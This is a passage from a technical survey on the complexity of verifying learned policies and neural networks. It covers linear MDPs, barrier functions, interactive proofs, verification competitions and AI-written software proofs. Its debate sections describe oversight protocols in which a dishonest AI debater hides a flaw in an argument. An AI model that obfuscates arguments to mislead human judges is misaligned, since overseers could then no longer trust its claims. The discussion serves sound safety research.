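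The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means that the cart drives slowly on input 0, and the successor does on input 0 what the current program does on input 1. To predict whether the successor is safe, an algorithm would have to determine what an arbitrary program does on input 1, which is undecidable. If every version is a network of fixed size, however, the developer can build the successor and check it before using it. That check is decidable but may be coNP-hard.

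### Showing that a policy is near-optimal

A developer may also want to show that a policy is near-optimal. Test runs give a close estimate of the policy's value, which is a lower bound on the best achievable value. The developer also needs an upper bound, which requires showing that no other policy does much better.

Sometimes a crude upper bound is enough to show that a policy is close to optimal. The cart that slows down on wet floor gets an average total reward of 5.25 over three stretches. The reward for each stretch is at most 2, so no policy can get more than 6 in total, and the cart's policy is within 0.75 of the best.

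In the environment with a hidden clause, where the agent commits to a fixed sequence of moves, a good upper bound on the best value can be intractable to compute. If each clause has three different variables, a simple algorithm finds a sequence that satisfies at least seven eighths of the clauses. Suppose this sequence has value 0.88. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the best value is 1, so the sequence is not within 0.1 of optimal. If no assignment satisfies much more than seven eighths of the clauses, the sequence is within 0.1 of optimal. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to tell these two cases apart, so no polynomial-time algorithm can correctly certify near-optimality in all such environments unless P = NP.

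The developer knows the whole formula in this example, so more data wouldn't help. More training might find a better sequence, which would settle the question. But if training stops making progress, there may still be a better policy that the algorithm can't find.

When the agent sees the full state, an upper bound can take the form of a function U that assigns a number to every state, with the current step counted as part of the state. If U is at least 0 at the end of a run and satisfies

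U(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

for every state s and action a, where the sum runs over the next states s′, then no policy earns more than U(s) from state s. The proof works backwards from the last step. For the cart, U can be 2 times the number of remaining steps.

With S states and A actions, a checker has to confirm SA inequalities, which is easy if there are few enough states to list. But a warehouse floor with 200 tiles, each wet or dry, has about 1.6 × 10^60 states, too many to check one by one. The claim that the inequality holds in every state is then another claim about every input, and a single state where it fails would invalidate the bound.

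## Extra structure and supplied proofs that make the task tractable

A hardness result for a class of environments need not hold for a smaller class with more structure. For example, informative sensors speed up planning under partial observation, and allowing a small overshoot makes problems with a single budget tractable. Assumptions about transitions can also make learning tractable, but a developer then has to establish that they hold. Another option is to leave the search to someone else and check only the result.

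### Linear transitions

The 2022 hardness theorem assumes that the optimal values are linear in known features. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it by

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ and r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩.

Here φ(s, a) is a known list of d features, while θ and the d functions in μ are unknown. In one simple case, each function in μ is a distribution over next states, and an action's features are the probabilities of drawing from each distribution. An action with features (0.7, 0.3) leads to a state from the first distribution 70% of the time and from the second 30%.

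Suppose the learner has some estimate V of the values at the next step. The expected value after taking action a is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), Σ μ(s′) V(s′)⟩,

where both sums run over the next states s′. The last sum is just a list of d numbers, so the expected value is linear in the features whatever V is. The learner can estimate these numbers by ordinary regression on the transitions it has observed.

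The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then adds an uncertainty bonus proportional to 1/√m, where m is effectively the number of times the agent has seen that combination of features. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so it either earns a high reward or collects data where it has little. Theorists call this local optimism. Global optimism instead searches for the most promising weights at all steps together, which is a nonconvex problem with no known efficient solution. Local optimism's bonuses make the value estimates nonlinear, but in a linear MDP the regression at the preceding step still has a target that is linear in the features.

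The regret bound of Jin and colleagues implies that about d³H⁴/ε² runs, up to logarithmic factors, bring the average loss per run down to ε. The running time is also polynomial, and neither it nor the number of runs depends on the number of states.

The hard environments from the 2022 proof can't be linear MDPs with a moderate number of features, d. If k state-action pairs lead with certainty to k different states, their feature lists must be linearly independent, so d is at least k. The hard environments have deterministic transitions, and their number of states must grow faster than any polynomial, since otherwise a learner could list them. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework*, proved more generally that a linear MDP needs at least S/U features, where S is the number of states and U is the largest number of states that can directly follow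 another. The warehouse floor with 40 tiles has 2^40 states. If at most 1,000 of them can follow any given state, a linear model needs about a billion features.

Data can refute the linearity assumption but can't confirm it for states the agent has never visited. The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. If the true transition probabilities differ from a linear model by at most ζ in total variation, the loss per run grows by about ζdH², where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With 100 features and 30 steps, this added loss is smaller than the largest possible total reward for a run only if ζ is below roughly 1/3,000. A developer would need a great deal of data to verify such a close fit even for one state and action.

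### Linear backups with deterministic transitions

Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker assumption than a linear MDP. It requires the backup of every linear function to be linear. The backup of a function is the expected reward of an action plus the highest value that the function gives to any action in the next state. In a linear MDP, even nonlinear functions have linear backups, so bonuses cause no trouble. Under completeness alone, the usual bonuses can make the next regression target nonlinear, and local optimism fails.

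*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an algorithm that uses bonuses whose backups stay linear. With A actions, the algorithm takes (HdA/ε)^(O(A)) samples and time, which is polynomial for two or three actions but exponential in A. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) handles large action sets when each action leads to one definite next state. Its method adds random noise to the regressions only in directions the data doesn't cover, and it needs an oracle that finds the highest-scoring features among all states and actions.

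The algorithm in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) does not need that oracle. It only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by trying every action if there are finitely many. The starting state and the rewards may be random.

The algorithm first explores one step of the run at a time, keeping a list of the feature directions it can already reach at that step. To find a new one, it defines a reward for moving in a direction outside the list and computes a policy that maximises this reward. If test runs with that policy leave the known directions often enough, the algorithm adds a direction to the list and searches again. It can add at most d directions per step. The exploration rewards and the transitions are noiseless, so the regressions have exact solutions and errors don't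 build up from step to step.

The algorithm needs little data because, among n + 1 independent samples of a list of d features, the chance that the last one lies outside the span of the others is at most d/(n + 1). With 20 features and 1,999 earlier samples, that chance is at most 1%. After exploring, the algorithm estimates the real reward at each step by regression and plans as if the estimate were exact.

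This guarantee also assumes that immediate rewards are linear in the features. The 2022 environments have deterministic transitions and noisy final rewards, so they must violate either this assumption or completeness. Otherwise, the algorithm would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. They violate at least the linear reward assumption, because the immediate reward before the horizon is zero except at the solution. A linear function of the features is a polynomial of degree r in the assignment, but a polynomial that is nonzero at only one of the 2^n assignments has degree n.

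Adding features can destroy completeness. Suppose a cart chooses between two aisles that lead to equally rewarding bays. With a single feature that is always 1, every backup is linear. Suppose we then add a feature at the second step that distinguishes the bays. A linear function can now value the left bay at 1 and the right bay at 0, so its backup gives the two aisles different values. But both aisles still have only the constant feature, so no linear function can represent that backup. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example.

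Ke and colleagues assume instead that every policy has a linear action-value function, which stays true when features are added. Earlier efficient algorithms for this case needed a simulator that could return to a visited state. Theirs doesn't need one if transitions are deterministic. It uses only the part of each run that starts at the last poorly explored step, and it freezes the policy in states that it has explored well. The recorded rewards therefore stay valid estimates when the policy changes elsewhere. About d²H⁶/ε² runs are enough for an average loss of ε.

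Determinism is the easiest of these assumptions to check in software. Ke and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks such as CartPole and the MuJoCo robot simulations are random mainly in their starting state. Physical systems are at best approximately deterministic, since a real cart's wheels slip, for example. As of July 2026, it was still unknown whether an efficient algorithm exists under completeness when transitions are random and there are many actions.

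### A gap between the best action and the next best

When one action in each state is clearly the best, rough value estimates are enough to identify it. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) defines the gap ρ as the smallest difference in optimal value, over all states, between a best action and an action that isn't best. Its algorithm predicts an action's value by regression where it has enough data and otherwise explores from there to find the value. An error well below ρ doesn't change which action looks best, so it doesn't affect the values computed for earlier steps. With deterministic transitions and noisy rewards, the algorithm needs a number of runs polynomial in d, H and 1/ρ. The values may deviate from linearity by up to about ρ/√d.

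In the 2022 environment, a wrong flip at the start lowers the value by an amount only polynomially small in the number of features, which wouldn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. But ρ is defined over every state, and with 100 variables and r = 8, a wrong flip on the last move before the horizon lowers the value by less than 2 × 10^(−113). The bound on the number of runs grows with 1/ρ², so it exceeds 10^225.

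A large gap doesn't help in every environment. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) constructs environments with random transitions, exponentially many actions and a constant gap. At every step, the run falls into a dead end with probability at least 1/2. The agent learns about the best action only by trying it or by surviving to the last step, and the chance of surviving 20 steps is below one in a million. Learning therefore takes a number of runs exponential in the smaller of d and H. With a simulator that can start from any state, polynomially many samples are enough.

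A large gap is also hard to confirm, and many ordinary tasks contain near-ties. If two routes through the warehouse differ by a centimetre, ρ is tiny, even though taking the longer one hardly matters.

### When the features are unknown

So far the learner has known the features φ. In low-rank MDPs, which include block MDPs, it has to find φ as well as μ.

*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an actor-critic algorithm for low-rank MDPs. In each round, the algorithm fits a transition model to the data, adds exploration bonuses to the rewards and works backwards through the steps. At each step, the critic estimates the value of each action under the policy already chosen for the later steps, and the actor takes the best one. About H⁵d³A² log|Θ|/ε² runs are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where Θ is the set of candidate models.

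Earlier algorithms needed an oracle that finds the best policy in one model or over all models consistent with the data. Huang and colleagues' algorithm needs only a truncated policy evaluation oracle, which estimates the value of a fixed policy and caps the estimate at the largest possible remaining reward. Ordinary regression can implement this oracle if the learner can simulate the fitted model.

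Two demanding requirements remain: the low-rank assumption and an efficient oracle that finds a model fitting the data almost as well as the best one in Θ. Huang and colleagues count this fitting as supervised learning, but in the cryptographic environments the secret is part of the transition model, so fitting the model can itself be intractable. Those environments satisfy the low-rank assumption, but an efficient oracle may not exist for them.

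The other requirement is a sampling distribution that covers the states the best policy would visit. A constant C measures how poor the coverage is, and the oracle's error must be below ε/(4CAH). Huang and colleagues call this assumption mild and suggest sampling uniformly, but on the floor with 40 tiles, C can then be as large as 2^40 if the best policy is concentrated on a single state. Even with C = 100, two actions, ten steps and ε = 1, the error must be below 1/8,000.

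Another way to save computation is to call the oracles less often. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows how to learn linear MDPs with a number of estimation and planning calls that grows only as H log T over T runs, though each call still requires solving an estimation or planning problem.

### Barrier functions

With a certificate, a developer doesn't have to know how anyone found the answer. For control policies, a common kind is the barrier function, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x and meets three conditions:

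- B is at least 0 at every possible starting state.
- B is negative at every unsafe state.
- If B is at least 0 at one step, it is at least 0 at the next.

A run that starts safely then stays safe forever, by induction.

Suppose a cart is x metres from the edge of a loading dock and should stop 1 metre away. At each step it covers half the remaining distance to that point, and its wheels may slip by up to 0.2 metres in either direction. Its next position is

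x′ = (x + 1)/2 + w, where w is between −0.2 and 0.2.

Take B(x) = x − 0.6. Substituting gives B(x′) = B(x)/2 + 0.2 + w, which is at least B(x)/2. A cart that starts at least 0.6 metres from the edge therefore always stays at least that far away. This short calculation covers infinitely many runs of unlimited length, but it depends on the bound on slipping. If the wheels could slip by 0.6 metres, repeated slips of that size towards the edge would take the cart over it.

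The prover has to find B, and the verifier has to check the three conditions. The third condition is a claim about every state, and checking it can be coNP-hard when there are many state variables or the policy is a neural network. For polynomial systems, the prover can make this check easier by writing the expression that must never be negative as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals (x − 2)² + 1, which the verifier can confirm by multiplying out. Some polynomials in several variables are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so a safe system may have no proof of this form.

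A barrier function can also make an unverified policy safe. Suppose a neural network proposes how far the cart should move, and a filter blocks any forward move of more than x − 0.8 metres. After the worst slip, the cart is at least 0.6 metres from the edge. At exactly 0.6 metres, the filter forces it to reverse by at least 0.2 metres. The developer therefore has to prove that the cart can always make a permitted move, but nothing about the network. The filter needs an accurate measurement of x.

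### Interactive proofs

A prover can convince a verifier who asks random questions that a policy is safe on every input, even without a short written proof. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed in 1990 how a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier, with only a tiny chance of error, that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

For example, suppose a policy has two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, and is unsafe only when a is true and b is false. The polynomial a(1 − b) is 1 on that input and 0 on the other three, so its sum over all four inputs is the number of unsafe inputs. A dishonest prover claims the sum is 0.

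The verifier asks for the sum over b alone, as a polynomial in a. The correct answer is a, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support the false claim, the prover must send a different polynomial whose values add up to 0, such as 2a − 1. The verifier then picks a random whole number for a from 0 to 999. The two polynomials agree only at a = 1. If the verifier picks 5, for example, the prover has to defend the value 9 when the correct value is 5. The verifier repeats the procedure for b, then computes a(1 − b) itself at the chosen numbers. The prover has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection in each round.

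With n inputs, the protocol takes n rounds and the verifier does polynomial work. The guarantee covers the whole policy and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. But the protocol doesn't make the search easier. An honest prover still has to compute sums over up to 2^n combinations of input values, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every formula.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies claims about data, with provers that also run in polynomial time. The verifier has random labelled examples and must check whether a proposed predictor is nearly as accurate as the best in some class.

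In noisy parity, for example, finding the secret from random equations appears to be intractable, but a prover who knows the secret can send it. Suppose the verifier finds that the proposed secret violates 10% of the equations. Its correlation with the labels is then 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the equations are uniformly random, the squared correlations of all possible secrets add up to at most 1. Any other secret therefore has a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 and violates at least 20% of the equations.

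This shortcut fails when the best candidate violates more than about 15%. Goldwasser and colleagues give an interactive protocol for a broader class of functions, those that combine a few parities. The prover can search efficiently because it may choose which inputs to have labelled. The verifier needs only random examples. It hides inputs with known labels among its questions, so it is likely to catch a prover that often gives false answers.

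For one class, verification takes roughly the square root of the number of examples that learning takes, while for another it takes about as many as learning. The guarantee from verification covers only average accuracy, just like a guarantee from test runs.

### Models that prove their own outputs

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to give a proof with each answer. For example, when asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and adds the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 1 × 212 − 1 × 159, so none can be larger than 53.

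The verifier does a few multiplications and divisions. The model has to find both the answer and the coefficients. It learns to do this by imitating accepted proofs or from whether the verifier accepts its attempts. The method assumes that the task has an exact definition of correctness and an efficient verifier. No model can get a wrong answer accepted, except with a small probability if the verifier uses randomness. The model's ability to prove its correct answers depends on training and holds only on average over inputs.

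An accepted proof covers only one output, so the proof for 212 and 159 gives no information about the model's answer for the next pair. A developer who relies on such proofs for an agent must require one before every action and have a safe fallback for when a proof fails. The proved statement must also be strong enough to protect later steps. Proving "This move causes no damage now" doesn't prevent the cart from entering a position where damage is unavoidable. A barrier condition is strong enough, because if every action keeps B at 0 or above, the whole run is safe.

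### Debate between provers

Some questions have no exact definition of correctness and depend on human judgment. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018 and showed that a polynomial-time judge could in principle decide any problem in PSPACE, but the honest debater might need exponential time.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also limits the honest debater's work. Suppose a computation of T steps, some of them human judgments, leads to the right answer. One debater states the result of every step, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs about T log T steps of work, and the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with T. When the judgments are random, that number depends on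 how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in their probabilities. The protocol assumes that people judge single steps correctly, at least on average, and that the honest debater can carry out the whole computation. If the only known way to show that a policy is safe is to try all 2^200 inputs, T is 2^200 and no honest debater can do the computation.

A dishonest debater can also build an argument whose flaw is intractable to find. For example, the debater could split the false claim that 8,051 is prime into "no factor from 2 to 29", "none from 30 to 59" and "none from 60 to 89". The third part is wrong, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. If the number had 600 digits, a fast test could show that it isn't prime without revealing a factor, so the honest debater would know that some part is wrong but not which one.

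*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three authors, changes the opponent's task. The prover splits a claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until a human can judge it. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, because it only needs estimates that the prover can't improve on. It can produce these with computing power comparable to the prover's.

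This guarantee assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimated probabilities. An argument that none of 2^200 inputs is unsafe isn't stable if it just lists the inputs, since a single false part reverses the conclusion. The prover would need an argument that exploits the policy's structure, and finding one can be as hard as verifying the policy directly.

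## Experiments: how far verifiers get in practice

Researchers run verification programs on actual networks and software and count how many claims the programs can prove or refute, because a hardness theorem doesn't show how often hard cases occur.

### How a neural-network verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a range for each of the network's inputs and a claim about the network's output. It usually first searches for a counterexample, for instance by changing the inputs step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to violating the claim. If it finds none, it tries to prove the claim by computing bounds on what each neuron can output.

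A network with two neurons is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose it computes a cart's speed y from two sensor readings a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval propagation, the simplest method, computes a range for each quantity in turn:

- a − b lies between −1 and 1, and so does b − a.
- Each neuron therefore outputs a number between 0 and 1.
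- y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too weak. It allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which is impossible because a − b and b − a can't both be positive. Interval propagation misses this because it treats the two neurons as unrelated.

A verifier can then branch on an undecided neuron, one that may be active or inactive within the given ranges. If a − b is at least 0, the first neuron outputs a − b, which is at most 1, and the second outputs 0. If a − b is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs b − a, which is also at most 1. Either way y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

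With k undecided neurons there can be 2^k cases, so good verifiers compute tighter bounds to avoid most of the branching. The leading ones bound each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, and so

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The sensor readings cancel, and the proof needs no branching. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up from layer to layer. The verifier then branches on a few neurons, recomputes the bounds and drops each case once its bounds prove the claim.

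### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. In the latest one, eleven teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams had taken part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

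The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a claim about it and a time limit. The time limits averaged about 140 seconds. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Many of the claims were about robustness, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer if no colour value in the image changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

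The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A deliberately simple tool that computes linear bounds but never branches solved 1,551, so nearly half of the instances needed no branching.

Better tools and hardware have made it much faster to verify the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In 2026, the third-placed tool, PyRAT, took under 3 seconds for each of the first 42 instances.

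The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability claim | 275 | 80 | 27 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 s | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
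| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 s | 80% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The classifier with 138 million parameters was easier to verify than transformers with fewer than 80,000, partly because some of the claims about it allow only one pixel to change. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. For the traffic-sign classifiers, the tools found counterexamples but proved no claims.

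The overall figure of 94% depends on the choice of instances. Nearly a third of them come from the sentence classifiers, and without those the winner's share falls to 91%. The participants also chose the main track, where a benchmark qualified if at least half of them voted for it. On the other hand, the designers of several benchmarks removed claims that simple bounds could prove. The 94% is therefore useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't estimate the share of claims about deployed networks that a verifier could settle.

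### What a timeout means

One benchmark tests verifiers directly on the reduction from 3-SAT. Its designer generated 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and turned them into ReLU networks with a construction based on that of Katz and colleagues. Four tools solved every instance. Two others, NNV and n2v, found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

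Other tools proved the same claims within the same 100 seconds, so those failures reflect the methods of NNV and n2v. An instance that no current tool can solve may likewise be easy for a better one. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A program called ReluSplitter makes a claim harder to prove by rewriting the network with more undecided neurons, without changing the function it computes.

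Success on 100 small formulas doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the theorem concerns how running time grows with formula size. Experimental evidence of intractability would have to come from formulas of increasing size, and it would apply only to the algorithms tested.

A larger experiment used 10,000 claims about each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 claims, or 5%. Using a wider version of one classifier raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3%. A wider version of another classifier, trained to withstand larger changes to the image, made almost no difference to the rate.

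The developers had trained all six networks to be easy to verify, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. The verifier could certify only 66% of the images as both correctly classified and robust.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave a total of 1,135 wrong or unsupported answers. One tool gave 955 of them, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The winning tool gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

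These numbers include only the errors that the organisers could detect. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool wrongly reports that a claim holds, the error is detected only if another tool finds a genuine counterexample. SobolBox, for example, may report that a claim holds after sampling and optimisation, without a proof. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the tool earned full marks on at least two benchmarks.

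The results for vision transformers are more troubling. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most claims with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

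Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the network in use, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and computers round at every operation. Rounding can make a claim false if it holds only by a tiny margin.

### Policies in closed loop

Most competition instances concern a single output of a network. When a network controls a machine, each decision changes the state in which it makes the next one. To verify a whole run, a verifier has to compute the set of states the system could reach after one step, then start the next step from that set. If the bounds on the set are loose enough to include states the system can't reach, this error carries over to later steps and can grow.

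In a version of the earlier loading dock example, the cart's wheels don't slip. The stopping point is 1 metre from the edge, and at each step the learned policy moves the cart half the remaining distance d to that point. The cart starts with d between 2 and 4 metres. After two steps, d is between 0.5 and 1 metre, so the cart is safe.

A verifier that uses intervals finds that the first move is between 1 and 2 metres, which leaves a distance between 2 − 2 = 0 and 4 − 1 = 3. The second move is then between 0 and 1.5 metres, which leaves a distance between −1.5 and 3, so the verifier cannot rule out that the cart is half a metre over the edge. At each step, the true range halves but the computed range grows by half, because the verifier ignores that a long move happens only when the distance is large.

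Better tools record the move as a function of the distance, so the new distance is d − d/2 = d/2, with no excess. But when the motion is nonlinear or the network has undecided neurons, each step still adds some error.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four such tools and 12 control problems on which their developers compare them. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The system has six state variables, and the claim covers 5 seconds, or 50 decisions. In another, a network steers a car with four state variables to a target within 10 seconds, also in 50 decisions. The car starts in a square only 0.05 units wide, with ranges of 0.01 for its heading and speed. Covering a 10-by-10 area and all headings with starting sets this small would take about 25 million proofs for just one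 narrow range of speeds. Larger starting sets may work, but the number of sets still multiplies with each additional state variable.

Errors don't accumulate in the drone benchmark in the table. Its developers trained the controller together with a Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the target state that should fall at every step. If V falls everywhere in a region around the target that the drone can't leave, the drone approaches the target however long the run lasts. So the verifier only has to check one step, as with a barrier function.

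The drone has six state variables, and each instance concerns the states where V lies between two given values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances within time limits that averaged 27 seconds, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. The model of the drone's motion was itself a small network trained to imitate the physical equations, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if that model is accurate enough.

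### SAT solvers

SAT solvers also rely on case analysis, and they succeed on many large formulas even though the problem is NP-complete. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver picks a value for a variable and derives everything that follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. If the cause was setting x₁ to true and x₇ to false, the new clause is "not x₁ or x₇", which rules out a quarter of all assignments. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the network competition, applies the same idea to neurons.

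CDCL solvers handle many formulas with millions of variables from hardware and software verification. A common explanation is that engineers build these systems from parts that interact in limited ways, so a contradiction often involves only a few variables. But the same solvers can fail on small formulas. For example, the claim that 21 carts fit into 20 bays with one cart per bay can be written as a formula with only 420 variables, one for each pair of cart and bay. A basic CDCL solver that refutes this formula has in effect produced a resolution proof, and Haken's 1985 theorem shows that the length of such proofs grows exponentially with the number of bays.

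Fortnow predicted on Computational Complexity in November 2026 that no version of the algorithms that refuted ETH will ever beat CDCL in practice. He also wrote in that post that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from codebreaking, that still need P = NP. Verifying large networks may be one such problem. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could verify any ReLU network, which is far beyond what current tools can do.

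### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Whether an arbitrary program can crash is undecidable, but AI systems now prove that many existing programs can't. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Each library has fuzz tests, small programs that feed it random data to try to make it crash. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no permitted input causes a crash.

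According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply when the input is smaller than 64 MB and the compiled program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux. The researchers represented the processor and Linux with a formal model. "No crash" means that the program exits normally, without a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

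Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

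The method also works beyond RISC-V, which is relatively simple to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more common.

A proof can cover all of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 MB without listing them. Suppose a loop reads the input byte by byte and checks before each read that it hasn't reached the end. The statement "the position is never past the end" is true at the start and stays true after each pass, so it holds for inputs of every length. Programmers usually have a reason of this kind for believing that their code is safe, and the proof makes it explicit. The 239 proofs show that such reasons are often available, but that figure includes only successes, so it doesn't give a success rate for software in general.

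A proof also covers only what its specification and model include. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzz tests on a formally verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the code that executes Lean programs, which was outside the proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so a proof that a program never crashes doesn't rule them out.

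Written specifications can be wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified programming and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and model.

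### Whether such proofs carry over to learned policies

The code that runs a neural network is ordinary software, and Claude could probably prove that it never crashes. But that proof would hold for any weights, including weights that make a cart drive fast over every wet stretch. A safety proof has to be about the weights, which involves two problems that most software proofs don't have.

One is the lack of a specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard, but no comparable document defines "wet floor" in terms of camera pixels. The competition's benchmarks use substitutes for a specification. In one, an image generator produces pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. For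 the sentence classifiers, the designers reworded each sentence automatically, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around them. A proof for the box may not cover other rewordings, and the box can contain points that don't correspond to any sentence.

The other problem is that training doesn't divide a network into parts with separate purposes, as a programmer divides software into functions. Claude can prove a statement about each software function and combine the results, but usually nobody can state what a given layer of a network is supposed to guarantee. The drone controller is an exception because its developers trained it together with a mathematical function used to prove that it is stable. A network trained only for performance may have no such function, and the proof may have to go through more cases than any AI system could write down.

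## What the results imply for formal safety assurance

The hardness theorems show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method gives the right answer for every policy and every property. Several recent papers use them to argue that nobody can assure the safety of advanced AI systems. A conclusion about a particular deployed system requires further steps, and most of these arguments fail at one of them.

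### From a hard problem to an unverifiable system

If P ≠ NP, every efficient verifier fails on some policy, but that policy can differ from one verifier to another. For one fixed network and one fixed property, the answer is yes or no, and a program that prints the right answer is fast. Complexity theory therefore measures the difficulty of infinite families of problems, not of single cases. Showing that a particular system can't be assured requires evidence about that system, for example that its shortest safety proof would be too long to write down.

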